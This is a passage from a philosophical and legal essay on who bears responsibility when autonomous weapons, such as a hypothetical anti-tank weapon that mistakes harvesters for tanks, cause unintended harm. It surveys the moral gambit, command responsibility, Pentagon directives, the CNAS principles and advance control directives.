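3. Understanding of consequences: she understood what the effect would be, its moral importance, and the blame or praise that would follow.
4. Choice: she was free to do something else.

These are stricter than the control and knowledge conditions, which a commander can meet without intending a death or actually foreseeing it.

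Suppose that the anti-tank weapon attacks a grain dryer, a large, loud metal machine that nobody had thought to test it against. The commander intended to destroy tanks, but that does not mean she intended everything that followed. She could not weigh a consequence that had not occurred to anyone. Taddeo and Blanchard think it is also hard to establish who caused the attack, because it resulted from many people's separate decisions, each harmless in itself, combined with what the weapon encountered in the field. They distinguish this from a malfunction that someone negligently overlooked, since the weapon worked as built.

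Intention and understanding are missing in this case, but the commander did cause the destruction in the ordinary sense, because the dryer would still be standing if the commander had not given the order. Taddeo and Blanchard set aside the condition of choice because, they say, philosophers use it to discuss free will in general, which has nothing to do with AI.

They conclude that nobody can fairly impose responsibility for the dryer on the commander, but that she can accept it, which they call a moral gambit. She uses the weapon hoping that nothing unforeseen will happen, and agrees to take the blame if it does. Designers and developers make the same gambit when they build the weapon. The proposal aims for "meaningful" responsibility, which has to be justified by a person's intentions and actions and fair given what she could know. She must also accept it as a judgement on her own character,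 not just as a representative of the army.

For the gambit to be acceptable, the commander must:

1. have full information about the weapon, the place and the risks, including the fact that nobody can foresee everything the weapon may do;
2. have a real option not to use it;
3. take every available measure, together with her institution, to limit the harm from unforeseen behaviour; and
4. voluntarily accept blame, as an individual, for results that she did not foresee.

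The fourth requirement distinguishes the gambit from the 2013 "blank check" proposal. Taddeo and Blanchard say that taking the gambit can never simply be part of someone's job.

The proposal does not fully explain how accepting responsibility makes up for the missing conditions. If blame is justified only when all four conditions hold, a commander who agrees to be blamed still does not intend to attack the dryer. The most charitable reading is that she intends to launch a weapon she knows to be unpredictable, and is responsible for launching it. On this reading, the proposal adds a requirement to Himmelreich's account: the commander must acknowledge the risk before she takes it.

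### What the armed forces would have to provide

A commander cannot meet these requirements alone. Taddeo and Blanchard make eight recommendations to defence institutions:

1. Buy weapons whose software people can follow directly. A separate explanation of an opaque program may misdescribe how the program works.
2. Find out what makes the weapon's selection of targets unpredictable, and work to reduce it.
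3. Make sure that those who decide on its use understand both the technology and the area of operations.
4. Give them the weapon's technical details and the history of its development and purchase, and pass on anything new promptly.
5. Use the weapon only where it is necessary and after weighing the risks against the benefits, including the safety of the army's own troops.
6. Keep the risk of killing anyone to a minimum, for example by fitting a remote off switch.
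7. Set up a process for identifying mistakes, assessing the damage and making amends. Amends do not cancel anyone's blame.
8. Audit the ethics of the weapon and of the process by which the army acquires it.

The third and fourth recommendations would have helped the captain who knew about the harvest but had never seen the test report. The first is much harder to meet. Few people can understand how a neural network recognises a vehicle in a camera image, so an army that took the recommendation literally would have to give up most weapons that rely on neural networks. A remote off switch is useless once the enemy has jammed the link.

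Most of these measures would make a launch safer even if nobody accepted blame for it, so someone who doubts that accepting responsibility in advance works could still adopt nearly the whole list.

### Why the gambit excludes lethal weapons

Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons. They classify a weapon by the purpose of its use, so an autonomous weapon is lethal if it is used to kill or permanently injure people. One used to destroy or disable equipment counts as non-lethal, even though it may kill by accident.

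A commander who makes the gambit with a lethal weapon is risking other people's lives, and Taddeo and Blanchard think her willingness to take the blame cannot make that permissible. They argue that using a weapon when nobody can predict whom it will attack breaks the rule of distinction, which protects civilians. They also argue that even if soldiers give up their right not to be killed, they do so on the understanding that the enemy will kill them only where military necessity requires it, and never in a cavalier way. On this view, a machine that kills a soldier by doing something its user never intended breaks that understanding, because he dies from a risk someone else chose to take. Taddeo and Blanchard grant that an army fighting for its survival might conceivably meet the test of necessity, but they consider this implausible in practice.

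The argument about soldiers would rule out too much. Artillery shells often land on a different trench from the one the gunners aimed at, and few people think this wrongs the soldiers there, who were lawful targets anyway. What matters is how far the results can stray from the user's intentions. Taddeo and Blanchard themselves object to lethal weapons only to the extent that they are unpredictable, so their objection would not apply to a weapon as predictable as artillery.

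Classifying weapons by purpose also gives odd results. By this definition, the Chasiv Yar quadcopters were lethal, but the Zaporizhzhia drone, apparently sent against a propane tank, was not. Taddeo and Blanchard can still condemn the drone's use, because they permit the gambit only when the risk of unintended deaths is as low as possible, and an attack on a city gas station clearly fails that condition. The anti-tank weapon is harder to classify. The commander wants to stop the tanks and may not care whether their crews survive, but she knows they will probably die.

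If the restriction holds, it sharply limits what the gambit can achieve. Sparrow was worried about deaths, and Taddeo and Blanchard agree with him that nobody may use the weapon in the cases that worried him most. Taddeo returned to the subject in a chapter of *Ethics of artificial intelligence in defense* (2024).

### Chomanski's objection

Bartlomiej Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, accepts the restriction for the sake of argument and asks what would happen to an officer who made the gambit and lost. He imagines Jay, a high-ranking official whose non-lethal weapon unpredictably causes serious damage. Chomanski argues that for Jay's responsibility to mean much, he should normally face some adverse legal, professional or reputational consequence. Jay may also feel guilt, which matters but doesn't change the institution.

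Chomanski doubts that Jay would face any consequences, and his main evidence is a drone strike in Kabul. On 29 August 2021 the US military killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, along with seven children and two other adults. The Pentagon first said the strike had been necessary to prevent an attack on its troops, then acknowledged in September that it had been a tragic mistake. An investigation found no violation of law. In December the defence secretary accepted two senior commanders' recommendation to punish nobody.

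He also cites a 2014 report on civilian deaths in Afghanistan, in which Amnesty International blamed the structure of American military justice. Investigations depended largely on soldiers reporting their own actions, and a commander decided whether a case went to trial, even when it might call her own judgement into question. There was also little outside scrutiny. Chomanski quotes one count that found only ten reporters covering the Pentagon full-time in 2010. If officers expect such leniency, they risk little by accepting blame, and they may use autonomous weapons where the benefits are slight.

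The Kabul strike is imperfect evidence because human operators carried it out, and if the investigators were right that the people involved made an honest mistake, it may have been correct not to punish them. But the proposal is supposed to cover cases where a person has done nothing unlawful and has agreed to take the blame anyway. The army would have to punish an officer whom its own investigators had cleared, and nothing in the Kabul case suggests that it would.

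Chomanski then supposes that he is wrong and armies do enforce the gambit. Officers might become too cautious, because they would take the blame for harm their weapons did but not for harm they failed to prevent. He compares them with American drug regulators. In the early 1980s, a team at the Food and Drug Administration was ready to approve the first genetically engineered human insulin after four months, at a time when reviews took two and a half years on average. The team leader's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

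Chomanski adds a military example because soldiers may be less timid than regulators. In 1995 Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Muslim men and boys near Srebrenica, with United Nations peacekeepers based nearby. The UN later allowed most of its missions to use lethal force to protect civilians. Twenty years after the massacre, the international lawyers Cedric Ryngaert and Nico Schrijver found that peacekeepers hardly ever used such force, partly because they "fear penalties for action rather than for inaction". Chomanski does not claim that fear of blame explains what happened at Srebrenica.

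Suppose that, in the farmland example, launching the anti-tank weapon carries a 2 per cent chance of killing one farmer, while holding back carries a 30 per cent chance that the tanks will kill twenty people in the town. The expected number of deaths is 0.02 if the commander launches and six if she does not. If she has signed to accept responsibility for what the weapon does but not for what the tanks do, she has an incentive to hold back, because she would not be held responsible for deaths in the town.

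Champagne and Tonkens respond to both worries in their later article. They concede that powerful people often escape punishment, but say this would weaken any way of assigning blame, and that their proposal "at least identifies the proper target". In Kabul, however, identifying the people involved was not the problem. As for excessive caution, they point out that an officer who gives up fully autonomous machines can still use less autonomous ones, which may offer most of the same benefits. That is a good answer when a piloted drone is available, but not when the enemy is jamming every radio link and the tanks are an hour away. An army could reduce the problem by also holding officers accountable for unreasonable refusals, though it would then have to investigate decisions not to attack.

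Chomanski does not want to abandon the gambit, but he thinks that anyone who proposes a way of assigning responsibility should ask how it changes the balance between wrongly using these weapons and wrongly failing to use them. Filler (2026) agrees that institutions are the problem, and attributes any accountability gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". Institutions can choose differently, but in Chomanski's account the commanders who would have to investigate are among those with the most to lose.

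### Whether accepting blame makes a person blameworthy

An army that punished every commander who signed might still punish some who did not deserve it. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener posed this problem as a dilemma for Champagne and Tonkens in 2022. If the commander was at fault, for example through negligence, she deserves blame whether or not she signed. If she was not at fault, blaming her is a mistake even if she signed, because agreeing to be blamed does not make a person deserve blame.

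Courts can convict people of some offences without proof of fault. Kiener replies that these offences are mostly minor and carry little stigma, whereas the commander would take the blame for something like a war crime. He adds that the law usually places this burden on those who profit most from a dangerous activity, and a commander who fights for her country may not profit at all.

Champagne and Tonkens answer that the commander is indirectly at fault, because she switched the machine on knowing that it might do harm, even if she could not know what harm. This is sometimes right, but then her fault lies in taking an unjustified risk, and her signature again adds nothing. In other cases she is not at fault. The commander who sent the weapon over empty fields at midnight in midwinter took a risk that the circumstances justified, and signing a form beforehand would not have made the farmer's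 death her crime.

Kiener's own proposal is more modest. He thinks people can make themselves answerable, in much the same sense as Himmelreich's, and that this includes a duty to try to prevent the same thing from happening again. An act of will can create this kind of responsibility, just as promising to help a friend move house can create a duty. The commander could therefore owe the farmer's family an account of why the weapon was there, without deserving punishment for the farmer's death.

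Kiener would also let people take on this duty after the harm, provided that they were involved in developing or using the weapon. Champagne and Tonkens reject responsibility that begins after the event, and say that a well-meaning celebrity cannot ask to go to jail for the genocide in Darfur. Their example does not count against Kiener's view, because the celebrity had no part in the genocide and is asking for punishment, unlike an officer who launched the weapon and then visits the family.

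Kiener (2025) has since made answerability without fault the central idea of a book. In *AI and Responsibility*, an article from the same year, he goes further, arguing that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. Wood (2024), replying to an article on collective responsibility, similarly argues that some human will almost always be obviously responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon. If Kiener and Wood are right, advance acceptance is not needed to create responsibility, although it may still settle who has to speak to the family.

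A signature can also serve as evidence. If the commander signs a statement that the weapon may mistake harvesters for tanks, she cannot later say that nobody told her. A promise to answer for "whatever happens" proves much less, because it does not record which dangers she knew about.

### Acceptance under orders

Both proposals depend on the commander's consent, but people in an army are expected to follow orders. Champagne and Tonkens use the word "voluntold" for people who are volunteered by others without being asked. They hold that responsibility passes to anyone who forces a commander to sign, and they would let lower-ranking soldiers formally record that they are unwilling.

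Yet they also made acceptance a non-negotiable condition of high office. A general who seeks the post knowing the terms may accept them freely. A captain who was already serving when the weapons arrived is less free, because she may face a court martial, or at least damage to her career, if she refuses an order to launch. Taddeo and Blanchard say that she makes the gambit only if she has a choice about using the weapon. So whether a soldier has a choice, which they set aside as a metaphysical question, is a practical question.

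Danger alone need not make consent involuntary. A patient who will die without an operation can still validly consent to it, and a commander who signs because the tanks are an hour from the town may likewise be choosing freely between bad options. It is different if her colonel threatens to end her career. Champagne and Tonkens rely on the comparison with medical consent but do not address its limit. The patient accepts a risk to her own body, while the commander accepts blame for a risk to the farmer, who has not consented to it.

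An army that gave officers a right to refuse without penalty might ask one officer after another until somebody agreed. That person might have studied the weapon more closely than the others, or might worry less. The army would need to record the refusals and the reasons for them, and show them to whoever signs.

A right to refuse responsibility also must not let commanders escape responsibility for their own choices. Suppose a captain writes that she is unwilling to accept responsibility, then launches the weapon on orders and sends it over the one field where she has seen people working. Her colonel may be to blame for ordering the attack, but she chose the field. Her duty to protect those people never depended on her consent, so her written refusal does not release her from it.

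## Responsibility shared by the chain of command and the armed forces

Besides the captain and the colonel who orders that attack, other people have a part in it. Engineers trained the weapon's software, testers chose what to try it on, officials bought it, instructors taught the captain to use it, and intelligence staff told her where to expect the tanks. Sparrow considered each candidate for blame separately and rejected them all, but some of his critics think he should have considered them together.

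### Dividing responsibility by contribution

Marcus Schulzke argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that superiors share responsibility for what a soldier does within the limits they set. Politicians choose a war's aims, generals choose the campaign, and each rank narrows the choices left to the rank below. Schulzke would place an autonomous weapon in the same hierarchy, so that its makers and its civilian and military superiors are responsible for what it does, each according to their contribution.

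This usefully directs an investigator to people far from the battlefield, but contribution is a poor measure of blame. An engineer who built an excellent tank detector may have contributed a great deal to a farmer's death without doing anything wrong. And if a tester hid the weapon's trouble with harvesters, and the captain launched it over a field where she could see people working, neither is less to blame because the other was also at fault. In Sparrow's own example, everyone was careful, so there is no fault to divide.

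Isaac Taylor's *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examines a different suggestion, that a group can be responsible even when no individual in it is. Committee votes show how this could happen. Suppose an army buys a weapon only if most of its three reviewers approve the sensors, most approve the training and most approve the limits on use. One reviewer objects only to the sensors, another only to the training, and the third only to the limits. Each item passes two to one, so the army buys a weapon that each reviewer would have rejected if asked for an overall verdict. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have used votes like this to argue that a group can reach a judgement that its members do not share.

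Wood (2024) replied to Taylor that in almost all cases one or more people are obviously responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon, and for everything that follows from it. The committee example partly supports him, because somebody wrote the voting rule and each reviewer could have protested the result. But "deploy" can mean a minister sending the weapon to the war, a brigadier issuing it to a battalion, or a captain launching it. If the captain received the reviewers' verdict as an unqualified approval, she is responsible for launching the weapon, but it would be unfair to hold her responsible for everything that followed.

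### Miller's account of joint responsibility

Seumas Miller (2025) explains shared responsibility through joint action, in which several people each do their part to achieve a common end. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. A drone takes close-up images, analysts study them and conclude that the soldier is right, their commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each person is individually responsible for his or her own part and jointly responsible with the others for the man's death. This joint responsibility is not divided among them, so adding another analyst would not reduce anyone else's.

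Institutional responsibility comes with a role. An army may decide that only the commander answers officially for the strike, although morally the analysts and the operator answer for it too. Armies can also redesign roles, which Miller thinks can close responsibility gaps. Perhaps nobody currently has the job of comparing the anti-tank weapon's test report with what farmers are doing that week. If the army gives that job to one officer in each brigade, that officer will be responsible for the next failure to do it, and the comparison might also save the farmer, which a signed promise to take the blame would not do.

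Joint action fits the drone crew better than it fits a factory tester, who may know nothing about the farmland or the captain's plan. For people like the tester, Miller relies on a simpler principle. Anyone who knew, or should have known, that a weapon could do unpredictable harm, and still helped put it into use, shares responsibility for the bad results. His article concludes that there is "arguably" no moral responsibility gap. In a policy note from the same year, *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, he drops "arguably" but allows that a legal gap may exist.

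He also suggests that criminal law could hold a whole military unit liable for very bad outcomes, with heavier penalties for commanders than for their subordinates. Many legal systems would have to change first. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) notes that German criminal law does not hold organisations responsible, and that the International Criminal Court can try only individuals.

### Miller's prohibition and control before launch

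Miller would prohibit lethal weapons that nobody can stop after launch, but would accept some that a human supervises. He argues that programmers can give a machine only stand-ins for moral rules, such as an instruction to shoot only at armed figures in a certain colour of uniform who are not close to anyone else. He doubts that any such instruction will reliably match the laws of war, because applying those laws takes judgement about, for example, what is at stake in the battle. He concludes that someone capable of that judgement must be able to override the machine.

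A weapon that needs human approval for each attack is better still, in Miller's view, wherever it can do the job. Where it can't, he distinguishes three kinds of supervised use:

- **Time to judge each target.** The supervisors have enough time and information to decide whether to stop each attack.
- **Too many attackers.** A large force of enemy fighter aircraft attacks, and only the machine can respond fast enough. The supervisors can halt the whole defence but cannot judge each aircraft. No civilians are present, though the machine might mistake an ally's aircraft for the enemy's.
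- **One attacker near civilians.** The supervisors could physically stop the weapon, but have no time for an informed judgement. Firing will probably harm some civilians. If the attacker is real and gets through, it will kill a great many more.

Miller accepts the use that leaves time to judge each target. He describes the other two uses as moral dilemmas and thinks either could be justified, depending on the likely outcomes and what is morally at stake.

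When there is one attacker near civilians, the override does very little because anyone who uses it is guessing. The important judgement is the one commanders made when they put the weapon there, and Miller accordingly holds them jointly responsible for the results. That is close to Wood's position, and it is hard to see why removing an override that nobody could use sensibly should make the weapon forbidden.

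Wood and Miller also agree on much of what makes an unpredictable weapon tolerable. Miller mentions a small payload, a short range, good sensor data, the absence of civilians, and software that does not learn during a mission. Most of these are what Wood calls operational constraints. But Wood, unlike Miller, thinks such limits can replace an override. If a commander had no way to call off the anti-tank weapon, Wood could still allow her to send it for half an hour over fields she had just checked. Miller would forbid the launch, however carefully she had checked.

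Miller finds it "very difficult to see" why anyone would design a weapon without an override. Jamming is one reason to do so. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, describes another case in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. From 1979 the United States had a deep-water mine called CAPTOR, which listened for hostile submarines and released a torpedo when it detected one. Nobody supervised it, but it ignored surface ships, there were no civilians at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. Miller's prohibition would cover CAPTOR because sinking a submarine kills its crew, yet an override would have protected hardly anyone.

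Work's history also includes a case that supports Miller. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System was a munition that could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders feared it would attack the wrong things, especially on longer or wider searches. A data link could have solved the problem but would have raised the cost and given the enemy something to attack. No captain ever had to decide whether to launch this weapon over a populated district, because leaders well above her had already judged the risk too high.

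The best argument for an override is that it can deal with events nobody foresaw, which limits set beforehand mostly cannot. For example, an operator with a working video link could save a farmer who drives into the field after launch. But if the enemy is jamming the link, Miller's rule requires the commander not to use the weapon, and whether that protects anyone depends on what she uses instead.

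### Whether the weapon resembles a subordinate

Commanders already answer for soldiers they cannot watch every minute, and some lawyers would extend that responsibility to machines. The existing doctrine, command responsibility, has three elements, which Spadaro sets out:

1. The accused was the superior of the people who committed the crime.
2. She knew, or had the kind of reason to know that the court's statute specifies, that they had committed the crime or were about to.
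3. She failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

To be a superior in this sense, the accused must have had effective control, meaning the practical ability to prevent crimes, punish them or report them to the authorities. The International Criminal Court judges who tried the Congolese politician and militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba listed signs of effective control, including the power to give orders and have them obeyed, to discipline and dismiss subordinates, and to send forces into combat and withdraw them. The court overturned Bemba's conviction in 2018 on other grounds.

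Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argued in 2020 that a commander's control over an autonomous cyber weapon resembles her control over soldiers, because she can direct it, confine it to an area or a period, withdraw it and replace it. Although a weapon cannot intend a crime, they argue that it can carry out the forbidden act, such as an attack on civilians, and that this is enough. They point out that a superior can be liable even if the soldier who committed the act has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. Peter Margulies would instead change the doctrine to fit computer-guided weapons. Either approach is attractive because prosecutors could convict a commander for failing to prevent an attack without having to find a guilty person below her.

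Spadaro rejects the extension. Commanders direct, confine and withdraw all their weapons, but this does not make a howitzer a subordinate. Training a soldier relies on the soldier's common sense and basic morality, backed by the threat of punishment, but a machine has no morality and cannot fear punishment. A commander also cannot court-martial a drone or report it to a prosecutor. Since the law defines effective control partly by the ability to do these things, a commander does not have effective control over a weapon. Spadaro also rejects the argument from excuses, because an excuse exempts a person who could ordinarily be guilty, and a machine never could be.

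Buchan and Tsagourias think reprogramming or deactivating a weapon can serve the purposes of punishment. Deactivation prevents a repetition, which is one of those purposes, but switching off a faulty lift also prevents a repetition and is not punishment.

Spadaro's argument is convincing as a reading of the present law. Lawmakers could change the law, but Spadaro objects that commanders would then be liable for crimes that no person had committed, merely because they were supposedly in control. Comparing the weapon to a soldier also carries a practical risk. Commanders can hope that a soldier will refuse a plainly criminal order, or hold fire when a child runs across the road. If they think of the weapon as a junior colleague, they may trust it to do the same. This risk seems real, since Spadaro cites a study in which staff at the Dutch defence ministry attributed more agency to an autonomous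 weapon than to a drone with a human operator.

Command responsibility still applies between a human superior and a human subordinate when they use these weapons, but only if the subordinate commits a crime. If the operator had no idea that the weapon would attack a harvester, and so committed no crime, the operator's superior is not liable under this doctrine. The superior may still be criminally liable for her own decision to take the risk.

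Once the commander and the operator know that the weapon has malfunctioned and attacked a harvester, they are on notice that it may do so again. Spadaro argues that the commander must then prevent further violations, if necessary by standing the weapon down until someone has corrected it. The commander can only do that if she hears about the malfunction, so she also has a duty to get reports on the results of the weapon's attacks. Before any launch, she must make sure operators know how the weapon works, how it can fail and how to switch it off. She must also understand the weapon well enough herself to judge whether using it is lawful in the circumstances.

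### What the Pentagon asks of commanders

Armed forces write such duties into their own rules. The best-known example is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revision added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group to oversee the process, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

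The US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons places few explicit requirements on the commander. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The directive's requirements for the department are more specific. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the department must test the weapon's hardware and software. It must also provide training, procedures and doctrine that let commanders and operators understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations "in realistic operational conditions", and it must keep these under review. Commanders and operators must use what the department provides, but the department fails in its own duty if it supplies the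 weapon without training.

The directive does not require anyone to supervise an attack. CNAS pointed this out about the 2012 version, which set up a process for senior leaders to approve or reject new kinds of autonomous weapon but did not require a human in or on the loop.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it. In a letter to the defence secretary that month, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked what would reduce the risks if a revision put weapons into service faster, shortened testing, or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. Shortened testing would itself limit their judgement, because a commander cannot judge well how to use a weapon whose faults nobody has had time to find.

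The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed stricter rules. Its draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June, would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, and record the data and logic they use to select targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If read strictly, the supervision requirement comes close to Miller's prohibition and goes well beyond the directive.

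The repository would help a commander whose unit has never had an accident learn from other units' accidents. But the draft assigns the Pentagon's operational test office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. If the office can't do the tests, the people who set its budget share the blame for what the captain doesn't know.

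### The seven CNAS principles

Work thought the directive said too little about how a commander should connect her decision to use a weapon with what the weapon does next. He proposed seven principles for use in combat:

1. A responsible human chain of command guides and oversees every use of the weapon, and sets its objectives, rules and limits.
2. Only humans decide to begin a sequence of actions that may end in someone's death.
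3. Humans never transfer their responsibility for using force to a machine.
4. Everyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon has enough information about its expected performance, the target, the surroundings and any civilians there. Clear doctrine and adequate training support them.
5. Once a human has begun the sequence, the weapon may complete it without further oversight, within the limits set for it.
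6. Humans have exercised enough judgement if the weapon's selection of a target is tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. Supervision during the attack is therefore optional.
7. Commanders act on evidence that a weapon is not behaving as expected or lawfully, and every unintended attack on noncombatants leads to an investigation.

The commander who launches an autonomous weapon must decide whether to use it, know enough to make that decision, and respond when something goes wrong. She and her superiors set limits on its use. The armed forces must provide her with doctrine and training, and others must test the weapon and review whether it is lawful before she receives it.

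Work and Miller contradict each other on supervision. Work describes a dispenser that releases 40 small munitions, each finding its own armoured vehicle within seconds. Supervising them individually would take 40 operators. He also warns that a general requirement for supervision could push commanders towards unguided weapons, which miss more often and may do more damage nearby. His argument is strong for the dispenser, which a human has aimed at a particular group of vehicles, but weaker for a weapon that searches a wide area for half an hour, because much more can change in that time.

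The sixth principle is too weak on its own, because a commander can make a deliberate decision while being badly wrong about what the weapon can recognise. The quality of her decision depends on the information that the fourth principle requires, most of which comes from other people. Work also writes that where a weapon's behaviour is very uncertain, "humans must take responsibility for the uncertainty", but does not say which humans. The commander is in the best position to reduce uncertainty that comes from farmers' movements, and the testers are best placed to reduce uncertainty that comes from the software.

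The seventh principle is the most useful to an investigator because Work lists the causes to look for, including faulty design, untested failure modes, poor training, bad intelligence, improper use and enemy hacking. Only improper use is clearly the fault of the person who launched the weapon, and even that may result from poor training. If investigators stop when they find an operator's mistake, they could miss its cause, and another operator could repeat it.

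### Authorising an attack in advance

Devitt proposes advance control directives, in which the people responsible would authorise a weapon's actions well before an operation, when they have time to think. She models these on advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. According to Devitt, people struggle to take responsibility in real time when many machines act at once, when a machine acts too fast to follow, or when it acts so slowly that people stop paying attention, as on a long underwater surveillance mission.

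Most of the work comes before anyone signs the directive. The decision-makers would work with the system in development, trials, simulations and exercises until they were confident that it could identify legitimate targets. Simulators would slow down a fast system so that people could go through each decision, and speed up a slow one. The directive would set explicit limits, which a legal review could examine after an incident.

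A directive for the anti-tank weapon might authorise launches over one valley between eleven at night and four in the morning, for no more than half an hour at a time. It could require that reconnaissance has found the fields empty within the past hour and that the harvest has not begun. Engineers would have to supply a simulator that reproduces the weapon's mistakes as well as its successes. Trainers would have to free officers from other work to use the simulator, and headquarters would have to draft the directive's terms with advice from lawyers and testers. On the night, the captain would have to check that the conditions hold. If the harvest has started early, the directive does not authorise the launch.

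Just as a patient's directive may not describe the illness she develops, the anti-tank weapon may meet something that no simulation included. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems will be predictable enough. She also describes the directive as a contract that places obligations on both the AI and its developer, but a weapon cannot have obligations. The useful obligations are those between people, such as the developer's duty to tell the captain about a software update that makes the old terms unsafe.

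### When the army's failings excuse the commander

Devitt gives three reasons why a person may not be morally responsible: someone coerced her, she could not have foreseen the outcome, or circumstances beyond her control made her incapable of making the decision. An army's failings can create any of these conditions.

The clearest case is deception. If a tester deletes bad results and the captain reads in a report that the weapon ignores harvesters, she has an excuse when it attacks one, because even a careful officer can't repeat the army's tests at the front. The tester is to blame, along with anyone who made it easy to delete results. But the excuse covers only the false claim about harvesters. If the captain also saw people walking in the field and launched anyway, the report doesn't excuse her.

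If the weapon arrives with no report at all, the army has failed the commander, but she knows that she has no information. She can ask for it, use something else, or choose a place where the missing information would not matter. If she does none of these, she is also at fault. Time pressure can reduce her blame. Suppose the weapon arrives in the morning and her colonel orders a launch that afternoon. If she tells him that nobody in her unit understands it and he repeats the order, he bears most of the blame for her lack of training. If she says nothing, he may not know there is a problem.

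The Patriot shootings of 2003 show how commanders can have a weaker excuse than the crews under them. The crew that shot down the Tornado could hardly have corrected the software or their own training in the minute they had. Ten days later another battery shot down the American F/A-18 after a different kind of software error, and that crew may have had just as good an excuse. But by then anyone in command who knew about the Tornado had reason to know that a battery could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. Those officers had had days to consider whether the batteries should keep operating in the same way.

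A commander's right to rely on her army also depends on what she knows about it. She can usually trust its next report if earlier ones have been accurate. But if she knows that the army has started to rush its tests, she may have to assume that the anti-tank weapon will attack anything large, metallic and loud, including harvesters, despite any assurance to the contrary in the manual.

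## When a deployment is reckless

To judge whether a commander launched the anti-tank weapon recklessly, an investigator has to ask how likely and how serious the harm was, what the commander knew about it, what military gain she wanted, and what safer means she had. The quality of the manual doesn't settle the question. A commander can launch the weapon responsibly over an empty field even if her manual is poor, and having an excellent manual doesn't prevent her from launching it recklessly over a busy one.

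*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), which examines how the law's ideas of intent might apply to software, explains that in the United Kingdom the accused must have been aware of the risk to be reckless. The court decides by its own standard whether the risk was unreasonable, so a commander who sincerely believes that saving twenty minutes is worth a farmer's life is still reckless. The article also reports that there is little concrete guidance on what makes a risk unreasonable.

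### Weighing the risk against the gain

A commander should count only what the autonomous weapon gains over the next safest option. Suppose the weapon has a 90 per cent chance of stopping a tank and a 5 per cent chance of killing a farmer, while a piloted drone has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the tank and a 1 per cent chance of killing the farmer. Choosing the autonomous weapon raises the chance of stopping the tank by ten percentage points and the chance of killing the farmer by four. That may be justified if the tank is about to fire on a town, but hardly if it is damaged and returning to a repair depot. If the enemy is jamming every radio link, the commander cannot use the piloted drone and has to compare the autonomous weapon with artillery or with waiting.

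Small risks also add up. A 1 per cent risk of killing a farmer may look acceptable on one night, but a captain who takes it on a hundred nights has about a 63 per cent chance of killing at least one. Whoever approves the repeated deployments should judge their combined risk, because the captain may consider only one night at a time.

### Four launches of the anti-tank weapon

Suppose first that the commander has read that the weapon mistakes harvesters for tanks. A reconnaissance drone has just found the fields empty, and the head of the village confirms that nobody is working tonight. She leaves the farmyards out of the search area and sets the weapon to switch off after half an hour. This launch is responsible because she has made the danger small and stopping the tanks is worth the risk that remains. If a farmer drives into the field anyway and the weapon kills him, his death is an accident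 and does not make her decision any worse. Himmelreich would say that she must answer for taking the risk, and she can justify having taken it. Miller would still forbid the launch because nobody can call the weapon off, but he would have no reason to accuse her of disregarding the farmer.

Now suppose that she knows just as much but launches at noon during the harvest, when three tanks are crossing fields where twelve farm machines are at work. If the weapon is equally likely to encounter any of the fifteen vehicles, it has an 80% chance of attacking a farm machine, probably killing the driver, and a 20% chance of hitting a tank. The flaw that endangers the farmers also removes most of the military gain. Launching under these conditions is reckless, and the philosophers have little to disagree about here. Even Sparrow's argument does not excuse her, because she knew how the weapon would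 behave.

The launch might not be reckless if there were one tractor among the three tanks, the tanks were about to fire on the town, and she had no other way to stop them. The risk to the driver might then be justified. The launch might still be unlawful, because the rule of distinction forbids attacks with a weapon that the commander cannot direct at the military target, however large the expected gain.

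Another commander leaves the manual in its box. She can see the harvesters working, but assumes that any modern weapon can tell them from tanks. She is negligent, because a careful officer would have checked, but she is probably not reckless. Himmelreich is right that anyone can foresee that a weapon may go wrong, but that is much less than being aware that this weapon is likely to attack those harvesters. An investigator should still ask why she didn't read the manual. If she left it closed because a colleague had hinted at what it said about farm machines, she suspected the danger and chose not to confirm it, which is much closer to recklessness.

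This commander knew when she launched that she had not read the manual. That matters because some philosophers doubt that people deserve blame for dangers that never crossed their minds. Devitt suggests that responsibility also extends to higher commanders. Perhaps a higher commander should generally understand the control directive for each autonomous system under her command and accept ultimate responsibility for deploying it, though a suitable summary would be enough for the most senior leaders.

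In the last case, the commander has read the manual and checked the fields. Engineers have tested the weapon against greenhouses and against diesel generators, and it attacked neither. They have not tested it against a generator running forty metres behind a wet, steel-framed greenhouse, and no reasonable test programme would have included that arrangement. The software combines the radar echo from the frame with the noise and vibration of the engine and classifies the result as a tank. The weapon kills a grower who has gone into the greenhouse to check the heating.

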